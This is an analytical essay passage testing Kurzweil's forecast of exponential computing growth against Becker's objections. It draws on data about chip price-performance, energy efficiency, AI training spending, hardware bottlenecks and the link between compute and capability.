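Kurzweil's answer is reversible computing, and his forecast depends on it more than his critics usually notice. To run on one kilowatt, the $1,000 computer would have to perform 10^23 calculations per joule. If a calculation is one arithmetic operation, that is ten billion times as many as the best chips performed in early 2025, according to Davidson and colleagues. Reaching it by 2045 would take a doubling about every seven months for twenty years. At ten erasures per operation, the last 3,000-fold or so of the improvement would have to come from machines that beat Landauer's limit. No law of physics rules this out, but progress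 in reversible computing so far gives no reason to expect it by 2045.

### Becker on heat and energy

Becker could have used this argument, but in his passage on Moore's law he argues from the size of atoms and names neither Landauer's limit nor Bremermann's. In interviews he has also appealed to thermodynamics and to the impossibility of using ever more energy.

The point about energy is sound, because once chips stop getting more efficient, doubling the amount of computing means doubling the power supply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that this share could grow about 100-fold. At one doubling every two years, that would take 13 years. Solar power on Earth could supply another factor of 3,000, enough for 23 more years. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add a factor of a billion and another 60 years, so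 exponential growth at this rate would reach that limit in less than a century.

This supports Becker's claim that the growth has to end, but not that it has to end soon. If chips also became three million times more energy-efficient, reaching Forethought's version of Landauer's limit, the energy available on Earth alone would allow about 40 doublings in total, or 80 years at the pace of Moore's law. Thermodynamics is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's timetable, which requires much faster progress, than to continued exponential growth over the next few decades.

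## Can computing power keep growing exponentially without Moore's law?

Kurzweil expects silicon chips to reach their limits, so the end of Moore's law would not by itself refute him. His forecast is about price-performance, the number of computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys on any kind of machine.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil traces the price-performance of computing through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved exponentially at first and slowed as it neared its limits, but by then the next one was ready to replace it. In a passage that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, he argues that the overall growth therefore "spans multiple S-curves". When a technology stops improving, engineers also have a reason to look for its successor.

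*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) extends Kurzweil's graph from Konrad Zuse's Z2 calculator of 1939 to a Google AI chip of 2023. Over those 84 years, price-performance rose about 20 quadrillion-fold (2 × 10^16), doubling roughly every 19 months.

More recent data show almost the same pace. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). The growth was uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and about 100% a year after Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. But over nine years, the doubling time was the same. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as fast per dollar, which is one doubling every 1.7 years on average.

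The trend Kurzweil relies on has continued even though transistors are improving more slowly, but it is too slow for his timetable. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second on eight-bit numbers. The 10^26 that he predicts for the mid-2040s is 39 doublings away. At 1.7 years each, they would take until the 2090s. To reach 10^26 by 2045, price-performance would have to double every six months. Kurzweil does expect the doublings to speed up, but there has been no sign of this in the past nine years.

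### Which of Becker's objections hold?

Becker accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking his data. Kurzweil's list of milestones in evolution consists mostly of steps towards human beings, and his list of inventions leaves out gunpowder and the railway. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any such list will seem to show history speeding up. This is a good objection to the law of accelerating returns as a law of all history.

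This objection is much weaker against the computing graph. Becker complains that the graph ignores the abacus, the ancient Greek Antikythera mechanism and Charles Babbage's analytical engine, none of which fit the trend. These exceptions show that the exponential growth began only around 1900, but they don't show that the growth since then is an illusion, because computations per dollar can be measured, unlike the importance of an invention.

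Becker is also right that nothing guarantees a successor will arrive on schedule. There have been five technologies so far, so there are only four transitions to generalise from. The three-dimensional carbon-nanotube circuits that Kurzweil expected to take over about now have not arrived. Price-performance kept growing as he predicted, but because engineers got more computing out of silicon, not through the mechanism he expected. This matters for the future because no new technology has yet begun its own S-curve.

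Becker's best example is human top speed. For thousands of years, people could travel no faster than a horse, about 35 miles per hour. Then trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets each took over from the last, and the record rose exponentially until the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles per hour in May 1969. Nobody has gone faster since. The Artemis II astronauts fell 130 miles per hour short of the record on their return from the Moon in April 2026, according to NASA officials cited in NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*.

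The human speed record rose through a chain of S-curves like Kurzweil's, then stopped rising when no affordable successor to the rocket appeared. The speed of light was still 27,000 times higher than the record, so a distant physical limit does not guarantee that growth will continue. The parallel with computing is imperfect because few people would pay to travel faster than Apollo 10, while companies are paying enormous sums for more computing.

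### One year's growth in AI computing

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It doubles every 5.2 months, four times as often as price-performance. Higher spending accounts for most of the difference, as the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

The table multiplies these factors for one year. Software counts as a factor because a better training method can produce the same result with less computing. The threefold figure is a common but rough estimate, much less certain than the other two.

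| | Growth in one year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | × 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Computing per dollar | × 1.49 | 0.6 |
| **Computing used** | **× 5.2** | **2.4** |
| Software | × 3 | 1.6 |
| **Computing used, adjusted for software** | **× 16** | **4.0** |

The product of the first two rows is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured, although the figures cover slightly different years. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the growth in computing came from spending. Only 0.6 of the four doublings a year came from the quantity on Kurzweil's graph.

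The growth in this table can instead be divided into growth in electrical power and growth in computations per joule. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing grew about fourfold a year. Its chips therefore did about a third more computations per joule each year, doubling every 2.4 years. An earlier Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found a similar pattern between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their power and cost each doubled, so efficiency improved by only about 25% a year.

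### More work from each transistor

If transistors are hardly getting cheaper, computing must be getting cheaper for some other reason. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law* describes a talk in which Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how a single Nvidia GPU became 1,000 times faster at running AI models over a decade. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, specialised instructions a factor of 12.5, and skipping multiplications by zero a factor of 2. Better manufacturing processes contributed only a factor of 2.5.

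Shorter numbers help because the work of multiplication grows with the square of their length. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 one-digit multiplications, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. Binary circuits scale in much the same way, so halving the length of the numbers lets roughly four multipliers fit where there was one. The numbers also take up half the memory. Neural networks tolerate the rounding because each result is a sum of many products, whose errors partly cancel out. But Nvidia has already gone from 32 bits to four, so only two more halvings are possible, to two bits and then one.

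Specialised circuits save energy mostly by fetching less data. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) lists the energy of one access to off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times that of a multiplication. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² numbers, so a specialised circuit can fetch each number once and use it n times. It can also control thousands of multiplications with one instruction, which saves more energy because an ordinary processor uses much of its energy to handle instructions.

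Matrix multiplication is also much easier than most programs to split across many processors. A large matrix can be divided into blocks, and each chip can work on its own block as long as fast links carry the results between the chips. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By Epoch AI's count, the record has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in September 2024, and is now equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

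Better memory and links can matter more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Figures for raw computing capacity therefore understate some of the recent progress.

### Huang in 2022 and 2025

In January 2025, a little over two years after declaring Moore's law dead, Huang said that Nvidia's systems were "progressing way faster than Moore's Law". According to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*, he explained that Nvidia designs the chip, the system and the software together and can improve all of them at once. He cited a thousandfold gain in ten years.

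The two statements are compatible because Huang was talking about what manufacturers deliver in 2022 and about everything Nvidia builds on top of that in 2025. Dally's factor of 2.5 in a decade supports the 2022 statement. But Huang also changed the measure, since he defined Moore's law in 2022 as twice the performance at the same cost, and the thousandfold gain doesn't account for cost.

The claim is far less impressive once cost is included. From the P100 to the GB300, performance rose 200-fold on Epoch AI's measure, which gives less weight to gains from shorter numbers, and 37-fold per dollar. Doubling every two years would have given 23-fold over the same nine years, so Nvidia beat Moore's law by a modest margin. Huang's other figure also shrinks when cost is included. TechSpot reports Nvidia's claim that its newest data-centre product ran AI models more than 30 times faster than before,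 but Epoch AI's figures give that generation, the GB200, only about 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar. Some of the gap is real progress in memory and links, which Epoch AI's measure ignores, but much of it comes from using a larger and more expensive system.

### How long can spending grow?

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. If a training run costs $1 billion today, ten more years at that pace would bring the price to about $276 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year.

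The growth in spending is already straining company finances. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings. Such spending has grown fourfold since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At the trend rate, the cost of a leading training run grows 43-fold in three years. That cost has grown so much faster than total spending only by taking a larger share of it, and the share can't exceed 100%.

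Electricity is another constraint. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 but is less sure about 2028, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

Memory is also in short supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, ahead of processors. AI companies are now outbidding other buyers for memory, and the market researcher IDC expects the shortage to help push the average price of a smartphone up by about 29% in 2026. The growth of AI computing is therefore making computing more expensive for people who buy phones and laptops.

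Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since, by about 2.5-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, the computing power used in each training run would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, about 49% a year, which is still exponential and close to Kurzweil's long-run average.

Better software could supply some of the growth. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that better algorithms often bring large speed-ups on the same hardware. Comparing AI with the brain gives a rough estimate of how much room is left for such improvements. Kurzweil puts the brain at 10^14 to 10^16 computations per second. At 10^15, thirty years of learning would take about 10^24 computations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 to train in 2020, and training runs have since grown roughly 10,000-fold,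 so training today's models takes a few thousand times as much computation as a person's learning. If software efficiency tripled every year, it would close that gap in about seven years. But the estimate depends on the figure for the brain. Becker cites a 2008 study, co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the brain could need as many as 10^26 computations per second. In that case people use far more computation than AI does, and the comparison shows no room for software to improve.

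### Dettmers and Fu on the hardware wall

Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware progress is nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do everything people can, will never arrive.

1. Computing means moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors made arithmetic cheap, but moving data over a distance remains expensive, so memory now takes up most of a chip.
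2. GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as shorter numbers and faster memory, and these are now used up. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
3. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs improved exponentially, this cost little extra, but now the bill itself has to grow exponentially. That leaves one or two more years of scaling.
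4. AGI would also have to do physical work, and data for training robots is too expensive to collect. Nor could an AI improve itself without limit, since it would face the same rising costs.

The third step fits the growth in spending well. The second is hard to reconcile with the price data, since chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Dettmers can reply that this was the last of the one-off gains, as Blackwell chips introduced four-bit numbers. But chips have improved largely through one-off gains since Dennard scaling failed, and engineers have so far kept finding new ones. His deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong about scaling.

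Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that chips running finished models often use less than 10%. He adds that the models of late 2025 had trained on old hardware, so the effect of the newest and largest clusters was not yet visible.

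Fu shows that chips could use more of their arithmetic capacity, but the possible gain is limited. Going from 20% to 100% use would be a fivefold gain, equal to one year of growth in training compute at the current pace, or four years of growth in price-performance alone. Dettmers's point about moving data also explains why so much of the capacity goes unused and why nobody should expect to reach 100%.

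Their disagreement is narrower than their titles suggest, because Dettmers isn't sceptical of today's AI. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that people who don't learn to use them will be left behind.

### From computing power to ability

More computing power doesn't automatically mean more intelligence. Becker cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues from MIT and the University of Brasília examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

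If that holds generally, each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of ability. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so it would bring 30 equal gains in ability rather than the billionfold increase in intelligence that Kurzweil predicts. The end of exponential growth in computing would also matter more, because AI would need continued doublings just to keep improving at a steady rate.

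The philosopher David Thorstad told Becker that intelligence could be defined so that it rises in proportion to computing power, but that nobody cares about that kind of intelligence. The ability to predict events, play games or pass tests doesn't grow that way. His objection is strong against Kurzweil's arithmetic but weaker against the idea that computing power brings large changes, since a linear gain can still carry a system past an important threshold, such as beating every human chess player. More computing power can also run more copies of the same system, and a thousand copies of a competent engineer would get much more done than one without being any cleverer.

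Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, while the computing power used for training has grown exponentially. That looks like Thompson's pattern, although the index's scale is arbitrary. The index has risen by 14 points a year since developers introduced models that reason step by step before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't. This change of method more than doubled the pace, so ability depends on more than the amount of hardware.

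Becker thinks AGI is "a long, long way off" if it requires something like a human brain with a body and a world to live in. He doubts that today's computers are powerful enough, and notes that a personal computer performs about a trillion (10^12) operations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's lowest estimate for the brain. But AI runs on faster hardware than that. A single H100 GPU, which costs about $26,000, performs around 10^15 operations per second, in the middle of Kurzweil's range. Becker's stronger point is that nobody knows how much computing power the brain has, or whether AI needs to match it.

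Events in 2026 suggest that it may not. In September, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to a century of work for a single agent. No one had to scan or simulate a brain for this. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such work because a computer can check every step of a proof.
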